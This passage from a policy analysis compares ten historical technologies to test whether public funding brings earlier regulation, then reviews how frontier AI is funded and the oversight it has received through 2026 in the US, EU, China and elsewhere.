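| Nuclear power | Public | 1957 | – | – | 1946 | 1954 | −11 |
| Nanotechnology | Public | About 2002 | 2003 | 2008 | 2017 | – | 15 |
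| Internet | Public | 1995 | 1987 | *By 1992* | *1998* | – | No such law |
| IVF, Britain | Private | 1978 | 1982 | 1985 | – | 1990 | 12 |
| IVF, United States | Private | 1981 | 1979 | *1986* | 1992 | – | 11 |
| Modified crops | Private | 1994 | – | 1986 | – | 1987 | −7 |
| Social media | Private | 2006 | – | *2008* | *1998*, *2025* | – | No such law |
| Aviation | Private | 1914 | – | *1911* | – | *1911*, 1926 | 12 |

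A few entries need explaining. In August 1996 the two agencies funding the American genome project issued guidance for large sequencing projects. Human Genome News' *DOE, NCHGR Issue Human Subject Guidelines* (1996) lists its main points, which included using DNA from several donors and making sure they could give informed, unpressured consent. The guidance is a partial measure because it protected donors but not patients who later took genetic tests. The American Fertility Society, a professional body, first published ethical guidelines for fertility treatment in 1986, according to *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues Impacted by Modern Assisted Reproductive Technologies*. In 2008 MySpace and then Facebook agreed with nearly all the state attorneys general on safety principles for young users. The 1998 entry for social media refers to the laws on children's data and copyright that already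 applied to the web when the networks appeared.

Some dates of first use are also open to argument. Nobody recorded the first consumer product made with nanotechnology. If it went on sale in 2003 instead of 2002, the voluntary scheme that the Environmental Protection Agency launched on 28 January 2008 (EPA, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program*, 2008) would fall within five years of first use, and the case would change from late to early. The Wrights sold an aeroplane to the US Army in 1909, so the delay for aviation could be seventeen years, but the federal law would still be late.

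### Counting them

In a strict count, which ignores the partial measures, two of the five public cases were early, since recombinant DNA and nuclear power had governance at level 2 or above in time. Modified crops were the only early private case. At level 3 or above, only nuclear power among the public cases and modified crops among the private cases were early.

Fisher's exact test, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, measures how surprising such a split would be if funding made no difference. Suppose that three of the ten cases were bound to be early, and that chance alone decided which three. There are 120 ways to pick three cases out of ten. The probability that exactly k of them are public is

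P(k) = C(5, k) × C(5, 3 − k) / C(10, 3)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. All three are public in 10 of the 120 ways, two are public in 50, one is public in 50 and none is in 10. The two-sided p-value adds up the probabilities of every split that is no more likely than the one observed. The observed split of two against one is among the most likely, so all of them qualify and p = 1.0. Chance would produce a gap at least this unusual every time.

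The most debatable omission is the acceptable use policy of the National Science Foundation's backbone, since it was a funding condition and was in force before the general public began using the network. Counting it makes three of the four early cases publicly funded. Four early cases can be distributed in 210 ways, and 110 of those give a split no more likely than the observed one, so p = 0.52.

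| What counts as early governance | Public | Private | Smoothed rates | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 or above, general measures only | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 43% and 29% | 1.0 |
| The same, plus the internet's acceptable use policy | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 57% and 29% | 0.52 |
| Level 2 or above, with all partial measures | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 71% and 71% | 1.0 |
| Level 3 or above, general measures only | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 29% and 29% | 1.0 |
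| Level 3 or above, with all partial measures | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 57% and 57% | 1.0 |

The smoothed rates are better guesses about the next case than the raw fractions. With k early cases out of n, the smoothed rate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if we had seen one more early case and one more late one. This avoids concluding that something never happens because it didn't happen in five cases. In the strict count, smoothing narrows the gap between public and private funding from 20 percentage points to 14.

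The gap between the two groups disappears once partial measures count. Level 2 is so broad that a thorough search would probably find an early voluntary code for almost any technology, and the search has probably not been equally thorough for all ten. Level 3 is the more informative threshold, and there the two groups are equal on both counts.

### Why a larger gap would prove little

The test was unlikely to give a clear answer with so few cases. With five on each side, p falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the gap is at least four cases, such as five against one. Even if public money raised the chance of early governance from 30 percent to 70 percent, a very large effect, a test on samples this small would reach that threshold only about 15 percent of the time. The high p-values are therefore compatible with a large effect in either direction and do not show that funding is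 irrelevant.

The choice of cases is a worse problem, because more cases chosen the same way would not fix it. These technologies have detailed histories because people argued about them. A technology that nobody feared or regulated is unlikely to have a literature on its governance, whether its funding was public or private. RAND's *Oversight of emerging science and technology*, written for the British research charity Wellcome, also uses ten case studies, picked from different countries and periods to show what had worked well and badly. That is a good way to learn about oversight, but it cannot show how often technologies become subject to it.

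The ten cases are also related, although Fisher's test assumes they are independent. IVF appears twice. Social media inherited the internet's laws, and the rules for modified crops came partly from a lawsuit over a field test that the NIH had approved under its recombinant DNA programme. The number of independent cases may be closer to seven.

The people who label each technology as publicly or privately funded already know how its story ended. Aviation could count as public because of its airmail subsidies, and the internet could count as private because its expansion was privately funded. The governance codes are also weak, because they record what a law requires but not whether anyone enforces it. The American reporting law for fertility clinics scores level 3, but *A comparison of assisted human reproduction (AHR) regulation in Ireland* notes that some clinics do not report, and that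 the federal agency in charge asks patients to tell it about clinics missing from its list.

These difficulties are worse for scholars who argue from a single famous case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which discuss the limits of the method. Toby Ord points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can observe what would have happened to nuclear technology without the Manhattan Project, for example. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe add that a single case is a sample of one and that the surviving record may be biased. Using ten cases reduces the sample-size problem but still provides no direct counterfactuals.

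Hatz still defends the analogy. She finds that writers use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to warn about policies that failed, and to make ambitious proposals respectable. These uses don't require the two technologies to be closely alike, so this is a fair reply to critics who merely list differences. But estimating a probability from the analogy does require a close likeness. *AI is (not) the new* (2026) objects that broad historical comparisons fail to isolate the properties they depend on. Nuclear technology is a good example because it combined public money, a terrible weapon, a rare material and a state monopoly, any of which might have led to the licences.

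### Encryption: strong control, little containment

Vermeer, in his comparison for RAND, picked out four traits that matter for governance: whether a technology poses safety or security risks, whether it has both civilian and military uses, how hard it is for newcomers to compete, and whether it depends on physical things that someone can control. The technology's funder is not among them. This is only weak evidence against the funding claim, because he calls his list a subset and drew it up to judge which past governance models might suit AI, not to explain why governance came early or late. But his fourth trait accounts for the case in his study that fits the funding claim worst.

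Until the 1970s, the Defense Department made and used nearly all encryption products, and hardly anyone else needed them. Then computers gave companies a reason to protect their data, and academics with grants from the National Science Foundation invented public key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that strong encryption would spread abroad. It tried and failed to get the Foundation to stop funding the research. Public funding therefore gave no single agency control, because one part of the government was financing what another wanted to suppress.

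The NSA then turned to the rules on arms exports, notifying a professional society of engineers that a symposium on cryptography would violate them. The press portrayed this as harassment of scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency began talking openly with universities, and they agreed that limited national security review of cryptography research was legitimate. For the next two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions. Companies could not sell strong ones abroad unless, for example, the system kept a spare key for authorised requests.

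The export controls were level 4, and they were early because they preceded most of the commercial demand. They probably slowed the global spread of strong encryption, but the determined users who worried the NSA most could still get it. Cryptography is largely knowledge and software, which people can copy and publish. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. New legislation and First Amendment lawsuits weakened the controls further, and the government dismantled most of them within a few years.

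The controls also made American software companies lose sales to foreign competitors and led engineers to build weak "export-grade" options into technical standards. Vermeer links this practice to flaws that researchers found as late as 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organisations in many countries.

If encryption were added as a sixth public case, the strict count would put three of six public cases at level 2 or above, against one of five private cases (p = 0.55). That would favour the funding claim, but it would count a policy that failed at its main purpose.

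### Do the rivals do any better?

The same ten cases can test other explanations. The next table uses the strict count at level 2 or above, in which recombinant DNA, nuclear power and modified crops were early and the other seven cases late. For each explanation, it compares the cases that had the relevant trait with those that did not.

| Explanation | Early where it held | Early where it did not | p |
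|---|---|---|---|
| Public origin funding | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1.0 |
| A visible catastrophe before first use | 1 of 1 | 2 of 9 | 0.30 |
| Military value | 1 of 3 | 2 of 7 | 1.0 |
| Physical materials that someone can control | 3 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 0.48 |
| A profession that wrote its own rules | 1 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 1.0 |
| An existing regulator with power over the product | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.50 |
| First use before 1995 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 0.20 |

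None of the rival explanations passes the test either, and coding them also involves judgement. But several separate the cases at least as well as funding does, and the case histories help to choose between them.

The only catastrophe on the list is Hiroshima. It largely explains why Congress took control of American nuclear materials within a year, but it explains less about how countries came to agree on international controls. Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it is too simple to say the shock of the bombings persuaded world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Building the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade, and governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof. Early rules can also come without a catastrophe, as when biologists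 restrained recombinant DNA research before it had hurt anyone. A success can draw attention too. Johnson writes that British institutions engaged seriously with the ethics of IVF only after a healthy baby was born in 1978, although Robert Edwards had set out the legal and ethical issues years before.

Military value predicts governance that protects the state from its rivals. It brought secrecy to nuclear research and export controls to encryption, but these do little for people who live near a reactor or rely on a weakly encrypted phone. The internet came out of a defence programme but had light rules. In aviation, the military argument partly hindered a civil law, because Mitchell's allies in Congress wanted a single department for all flying, while Coolidge wanted to keep civil and military aviation apart.

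Physical control seems a better candidate. All three early cases involve objects an inspector can find: reactors and their fuel, bacteria in a laboratory, and seeds in a field. None of the three technologies that worry people mainly because of information was governed early. Vermeer would count the internet as physical because governments can regulate its cables and equipment, and recoding it that way raises p from 0.48 to 1.0. Being physical was not enough to bring early rules, because embryos, aircraft and nanomaterials are physical too, and their rules came late.

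In the late physical cases, often no official had the power to act. No federal agency could license aircraft before 1926, and the voluntary body that licensed British fertility clinics from 1985 had no legal power to enforce its decisions. By contrast, three existing agencies could regulate modified crops. Nuclear power fits this explanation less well than the table suggests, because Congress created its regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, for that technology. Nanotechnology is a clear exception, and it shows that an existing regulator may choose not to write early rules. The Environmental Protection Agency already had a law on toxic substances when the first products appeared, but it began with a voluntary scheme and did not issue its reporting rule until 2017 (EPA).

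Organised professions look weak in the table because the strict count leaves out most of what they do. They often produce level 2 measures quickly, whoever funds the technology. Biologists with federal grants agreed to a pause in 1974, and privately funded fliers and fertility doctors had their own codes. A profession can also slow binding law, as biologists did when they lobbied against the bills of 1977. An organised profession may therefore predict early soft governance but have no clear effect on binding law.

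Of the seven explanations, the politics of the decade does best, with the lowest p-value. Kolacz and Quintavalla, in *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation*, looked much further back, at money, windmills and data storage devices, and concluded that social changes may matter more than technical ones for when regulation arrives. In the ten cases here, none of the four technologies that reached the public from 1995 onwards had general rules in time, although three had public origins. That fits a Congress that trusted markets and found it hard to pass statutes.

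But the 1995 cutoff was chosen after the results were known. Moving it back to 1990 puts modified crops in the later group, which gives two of five against one of five and a p-value of 1.0, the same as for funding. The period is also hard to separate from the kind of technology. Genomics, the internet and social media, the three cases that mainly involve information, all reached the public after 1994, so their late rules could reflect the politics of those years or the difficulty of controlling information.

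## Who pays for frontier AI, and what oversight has it received so far?

Frontier AI shares two traits with the technologies that governments regulated late. It consists mostly of information, and it reached the general public long after 1995, with OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nearly all the money behind the leading models is also private. If private funding delays oversight, frontier AI should have received very little oversight four years after that release.

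### Grants first, then shareholders

Public money paid for much of the early science. Chesterman (2025) writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the machine learning models behind systems like ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities. By 2022, companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. In 2021 the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone. The share of people finishing AI doctorates who go into industry has risen from about a fifth two decades ago to around seven in ten now.

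This makes AI's origin funding hard to label. Universities developed neural networks over decades, largely with grants, but a Google team published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. "Private" is the fairer label, because companies paid for the work that first made such models useful to the public. Kim is right that no public research programme produced the leading models, though public research contributed more to the methods behind them.

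Her figure of nearly 90 percent of notable models coming from industry was for 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports a share of 91.6 percent for 2025, with 87 models from companies and one from academia. The count records who built each model, not who paid for it, and that difference matters for China.

Private companies and investors spend far more on AI than the US government does. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their plans for the whole year at $720–740 billion. Stanford HAI estimates that the US government awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. These figures measure different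 things, since Amazon's total includes warehouses and the federal total presumably misses classified work, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one example of a laboratory funded by both revenue and investors. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, and that it raised $65 billion from investors in May. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. It published the prospectus on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 18 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), more than the $75 billion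 that SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, raised in June. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to go public in 2027. Even Google, which has large profits, has announced plans to raise $80 billion, partly for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

A company that lists on a stock market is still privately funded for the most part, because most of the buyers are private investors. Listing does bring some oversight, since anyone who sells shares to the American public must disclose their finances and risks. Anthropic came under this binding rule because it sought private money, and its prospectus ran to more than 400 pages.

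The rule protects investors, though, and barely covers anyone else. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also points out that the founders can keep control through a special class of shares. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to hold it to its mission.

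The prospectus also shows a reason for Anthropic to resist regulation. The company has signed contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion by Tully's count and roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's. Tully calculates that it cannot cancel about 70 percent of the commitments he counted. A rule that delayed a new model by six months would cut revenue while those bills still came due. The number of people with a stake in the company is also growing, since it set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). These financial interests are the late-stage obstacle to regulation in Collingridge's dilemma, and they developed within four years.

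### Governments as investors and customers

Some of the investment in the laboratories is public money from governments. State funds from Qatar and Singapore have bought stakes in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI. These governments do not regulate the companies, and they invest for much the same reasons as other investors.

The US government's best-known stake in the industry is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of the company, mostly by converting promised grants into shares, and did not take a board seat. Even ownership may not give a government much control if it does not also run the company.

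The state funds a much larger share of AI in China. Private investors put only $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025, but Quartz reports an estimate that government guidance funds, which buy shares in industries the state favours, have put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. Public money may therefore have partly funded Chinese models that the AI Index credits to industry. Stanford HAI also counts 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America, though these counts do not measure how powerful each machine is.

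European governments signed AI contracts worth about $3.7 billion between 2013 and 2024, nearly half of that in Britain. In November 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said that Europe plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The four American companies spent about that much every two weeks in the third quarter.

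American public programmes mostly help scientists use AI. The National AI Research Resource gives academics access to computing that they could not otherwise afford. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Its supporters compare it with the Manhattan Project. The two are similar in ambition, but the Genesis Mission leaves the frontier companies in private hands.

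The government is also a customer. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* describes federal AI contracts lengthening from short pilots to multi-year deals. But $200 million is little more than 1 percent of what Anthropic took in over six months, so the government cannot easily use the contract to set terms. It tried early in 2026, when the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In that dispute, the public funder wanted fewer restrictions on the technology than the private developer did.

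### The measures so far

The table lists the main measures aimed at AI, with their governance levels. The five-year window after ChatGPT's release closes on 30 November 2027.

| Took effect | Measure | Level | Months after ChatGPT | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven American companies promise the White House to test and secure their models | 2 | 8 | No legal force |
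| August 2023 | China's rules on generative AI services | 4, for services open to the public | 9 | In force |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order | 2, plus a level 3 duty to report on the largest models | 11 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to let a US government institute test their models | 2 | 21 | Testing remains voluntary |
| August 2025 | European Union's duties for general-purpose models | 3 | 32 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
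| January 2026 | California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | 3, in one state | 37 | In force |
| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act | 3 | 38 | In force, with a grace period for fines |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 2 | 47 | Newly signed |
| January 2027 | New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act | 3, in one state | 49 | Signed in December 2025; starts on 1 January |

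Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry. Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans and safety test results. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule but never completed it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed another order to remove regulatory barriers. Like the NIH Guidelines, the rules could be undone without a vote in Congress.

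Governments also set up institutes to test models. Britain opened the first in November 2023, after initially committing £100 million to a taskforce on frontier AI, and the United States followed. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. In these institutes the state pays its own experts to examine a private technology, which it rarely did in the older cases. This gives it some of the knowledge that Kim thinks it loses by not building the models. But the laboratories decide whether to give the institutes access. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but holds that other measures to control the pace of development would work only if the whole industry took them.

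The Paris Call also relies on voluntary compliance. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

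### Washington against the states

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, and for more than a year the main federal effort has been to stop states from writing their own. In July 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. By November, Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to pass a ban (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

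Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. The order created a task force in the Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal grant programme for broadband. This is a funding condition, like the one that bound biologists in 1976, but here the government is using its money to discourage regulation.

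In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state law. That seems right in principle, since federal law overrides state law only where Congress or a properly authorised agency has acted. No court had decided the question by late November.

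Lawsuits can weaken regulation even without a ruling. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring and lending. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, and before any judge ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a milder law that mainly requires companies to notify people. The Center thinks the change removed many important safety and testing requirements.

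The leading bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft, in June 2026, would have overridden state AI laws for three years and written some existing federal programmes into law (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, two of which California's law covers. But on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a version that would override only weaker state rules and let states keep stricter ones. Her version has become more important because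 Democrats take control of the House in January.

### How strong are the binding laws?

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest of the Western measures on paper. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026, the maximum fine would be nearly $1 billion. But companies don't need permission before releasing a model, so the Act stays at level 3.

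Enforcement of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models has barely begun. The duties started on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until a year later, and models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Companies could sign a voluntary code on how to meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, on high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants, but not the duties for general-purpose models. Four months of full powers is too short to judge the Commission, whose first fine under the EU's law on social media came more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began.

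California's law requires less than the European one. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required safety precautions and outside audits. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Each company writes its own framework, and no official decides whether it is good enough. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards it had promised in its framework, which OpenAI denied. SB 53 does go further than the European law in one respect, because developers must give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models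 they use only internally, which may be more capable than any on sale.

Defining the frontier by a model's training is a weakness. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) points out that models which gained their ability from later training in reasoning would have fallen below several thresholds despite plainly being at the frontier. He would regulate the company instead of the model. California does this in part, by placing its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ball wrote in April 2025 that the technology was spreading in the United States and much of the world with "very few tailored governance mechanisms", which was fair then but is less true now of Europe and California. His proposal, a level 2 measure, would let developers opt in to supervision by government-authorised private bodies.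 In return they would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse, which is an unusually good reason to join.

Regulators also know less about the technology than they did a few years ago. Stanford HAI finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models or how long they trained them. Congress increasingly gets its information from the companies. Between 2017 and 2025, the number of witnesses on AI at congressional hearings rose from 5 to 102, and industry's share rose from 13 to 37 percent, while academics' share fell to 15 percent. These changes support Kim's worry about lost knowledge better than the timing of the laws does. Chesterman adds that when governments turn to older laws, such as competition and copyright law, their lawyers are no match for the companies'.

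The most intrusive American inquiry of 2026 relies on an older law. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The agency's power over unfair and deceptive practices applies to almost any company, whoever finances it. The FTC is investigating the laboratories while arguing that some state AI laws must give way. Its inquiry could end without action, or in a settlement that binds only those two companies.

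### AI's score

By the five-year rule, AI has early governance at level 3 in the European Union and South Korea and at level 4 in China. In the United States, it has early governance at level 2 nationally, through the 2023 promises and the testing agreements. The California and New York laws are also early, but a single state's law counts as a partial measure, as it did for the older technologies. The Take It Down Act, which also covers images faked with AI, counts as a partial measure too. In the strict count, American AI would be the second privately funded case with early governance, after modified crops.

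The result depends on which product counts as the first use. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, in June 2020. If the window opened then, it closed in June 2025, two months before the European duties for general-purpose models began, and California's law would be late as well. The definition's wording, "first sale", favours 2020, but few people outside the software industry had used a large language model before ChatGPT, and a legislature could hardly have been expected to notice. Europe was clearly early counting from ChatGPT and narrowly late counting from GPT-3. Either way, it acted far sooner than it did on social media.

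### The same laboratories under different rules

OpenAI must meet safety duties to sell its models in France and must publish a safety framework because it operates in California, but most other American states have no law written for frontier developers. Its investors are the same in all three places, so funding cannot explain why the rules differ, just as it could not explain why Britain licensed IVF clinics and the United States did not.

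The location of the industry explains some of the difference in regulation. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 30 from Chinese ones and only 2 from European ones. European legislators had few local companies to protect, as with social media. Chesterman says that governments outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. But California, home to several of the leading laboratories, regulated them before any other American state did, although the industry helped to weaken the law first. Europe's position may also change as it pays for its own gigafactories, because the European Commission will then both promote and regulate the technology, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

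Existing law also explains some of this oversight. Italy's data protection regulator was the first authority to halt ChatGPT. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release and long before the AI Act, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the service was unavailable in Italy for about a month. The regulator used general privacy law, which already applied to every company handling personal data.

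China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The requirement applies both to companies that received money from state guidance funds and to DeepSeek, which was funded by the profits of a private hedge fund. China is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that public money brings control, even though the state share of funding is larger there and the rules came earliest. The rules are mostly about what a chatbot may say, and a one-party state that already censored the internet had both the motive and the means to impose them early. They don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

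The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who built them. These are the uses that governments pay for most directly. Britain made a similar exception in 1959 when it left the Atomic Energy Authority out of its nuclear licensing law.

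## What should forecasters expect of AI oversight if its funding changes?

The US government may soon own part of the frontier AI industry. On 5 June 2026, President Trump said the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont socialist, had made a similar case days earlier. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that the leading companies give American sovereign funds 5 percent of their shares (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

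Few older technologies have switched from private to public funding, as AI would. Nuclear power and the internet had public money first and private money later. The nearest case is British IVF, where the Medical Research Council changed its mind about funding the field, but the licensing law that followed owed more to the threat of a ban than to that change. Forecasters therefore have to reason from how each kind of funding has worked. The table gives rough judgements for the United States.

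| Who pays | Mechanism | Timing | Strength | Independence of the overseer | Openness to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investors | General laws, old powers, persuasion | Informal measures soon, a federal law later | Level 2 now, with a fair chance of 3 or 4 | Fairly high, though open to lobbying | Whatever disclosure laws require |
| Stock market | Securities law | From the first sale of shares | Level 3 on finances, little on safety | Fairly high | High on finances |
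| Government as main customer | Contract conditions | Within months | Level 2, for suppliers only | Low | Low, especially for military work |
| Government as part-owner | Shareholder votes, if it has any | No earlier than under private ownership | Little change | Lower than under private ownership | Little change |
| Government-run project | Direct orders | At once inside the project, perhaps decades for outside inspection | Very strong, except that nobody outside can stop it | Very low | Very low |

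### Private investors and the stock market

While investors and customers fund AI development, the government has no grant to attach conditions to, so it must legislate, use existing powers or persuade. Persuasion began weakly in 2026. The White House had drafted an executive order requiring a 90-day government review of new models. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* attributes the milder final version, with a voluntary 30-day review, to a pro-industry faction's victory in the White House. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and Homeland Security 60 days to work out the arrangements. It explicitly ruled out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

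Six months later the companies were under much more pressure. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say that a Senate bill to license advanced models would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If that is right, the companies already face something close to level 4, without a new statute or any change in who funds them. The administration could also drop this control informally, since it set it up that way.

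Three bills would give such control a legal basis. All of them would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act contains the licensing scheme. The draft SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before the companies use them internally, and would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. As recently as September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine the power to block models with an override of state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

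Congress has been slow to vote on AI bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. Any bill then needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Even a quick vote might come too late for the five-year rule, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. The Act would have had to be signed by the end of May 2026 for those measures to be in force by 30 November 2027, when the five-year window after ChatGPT's release closes. Only the Act's emergency powers to halt a model, which would start almost immediately, could still count as early.

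The rules that bind listed companies mainly protect investors, but forecasters can also use the disclosures they require. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, and they count the federal government as a single customer. Anyone can therefore check whether the government is becoming a major customer of a listed laboratory.

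A stock market listing also puts public money into private laboratories without giving the public any say. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, expects some of the biggest public pension plans to gain from the AI boom long before any sovereign wealth fund does. A state that writes strict rules could then reduce the value of its own employees' pension fund, but for a fund with thousands of holdings the loss would probably be too small to influence legislators.

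### The government as main customer

A government that bought enough of an AI company's output could write conditions into its contracts, as the NIH did with its grants. It might not need to be the largest buyer, since the National Science Foundation set the rules for its internet backbone while paying less than a third of the cost. But AI companies have many other customers, so the threat of losing federal purchases would have little influence on them unless the federal share grew far larger than it is now.

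Forecasters can be less sure of what the customer would ask for. In her Oxford thesis *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Leung (2019) modelled how the state, firms and researchers dealt with one another over American aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography. From this history she predicted that AI firms would face more legislation and more pressure to serve national defence, and that some would sell to the state with little friction. She expected researchers to lose political influence and the state to exert more control through tools such as export controls.

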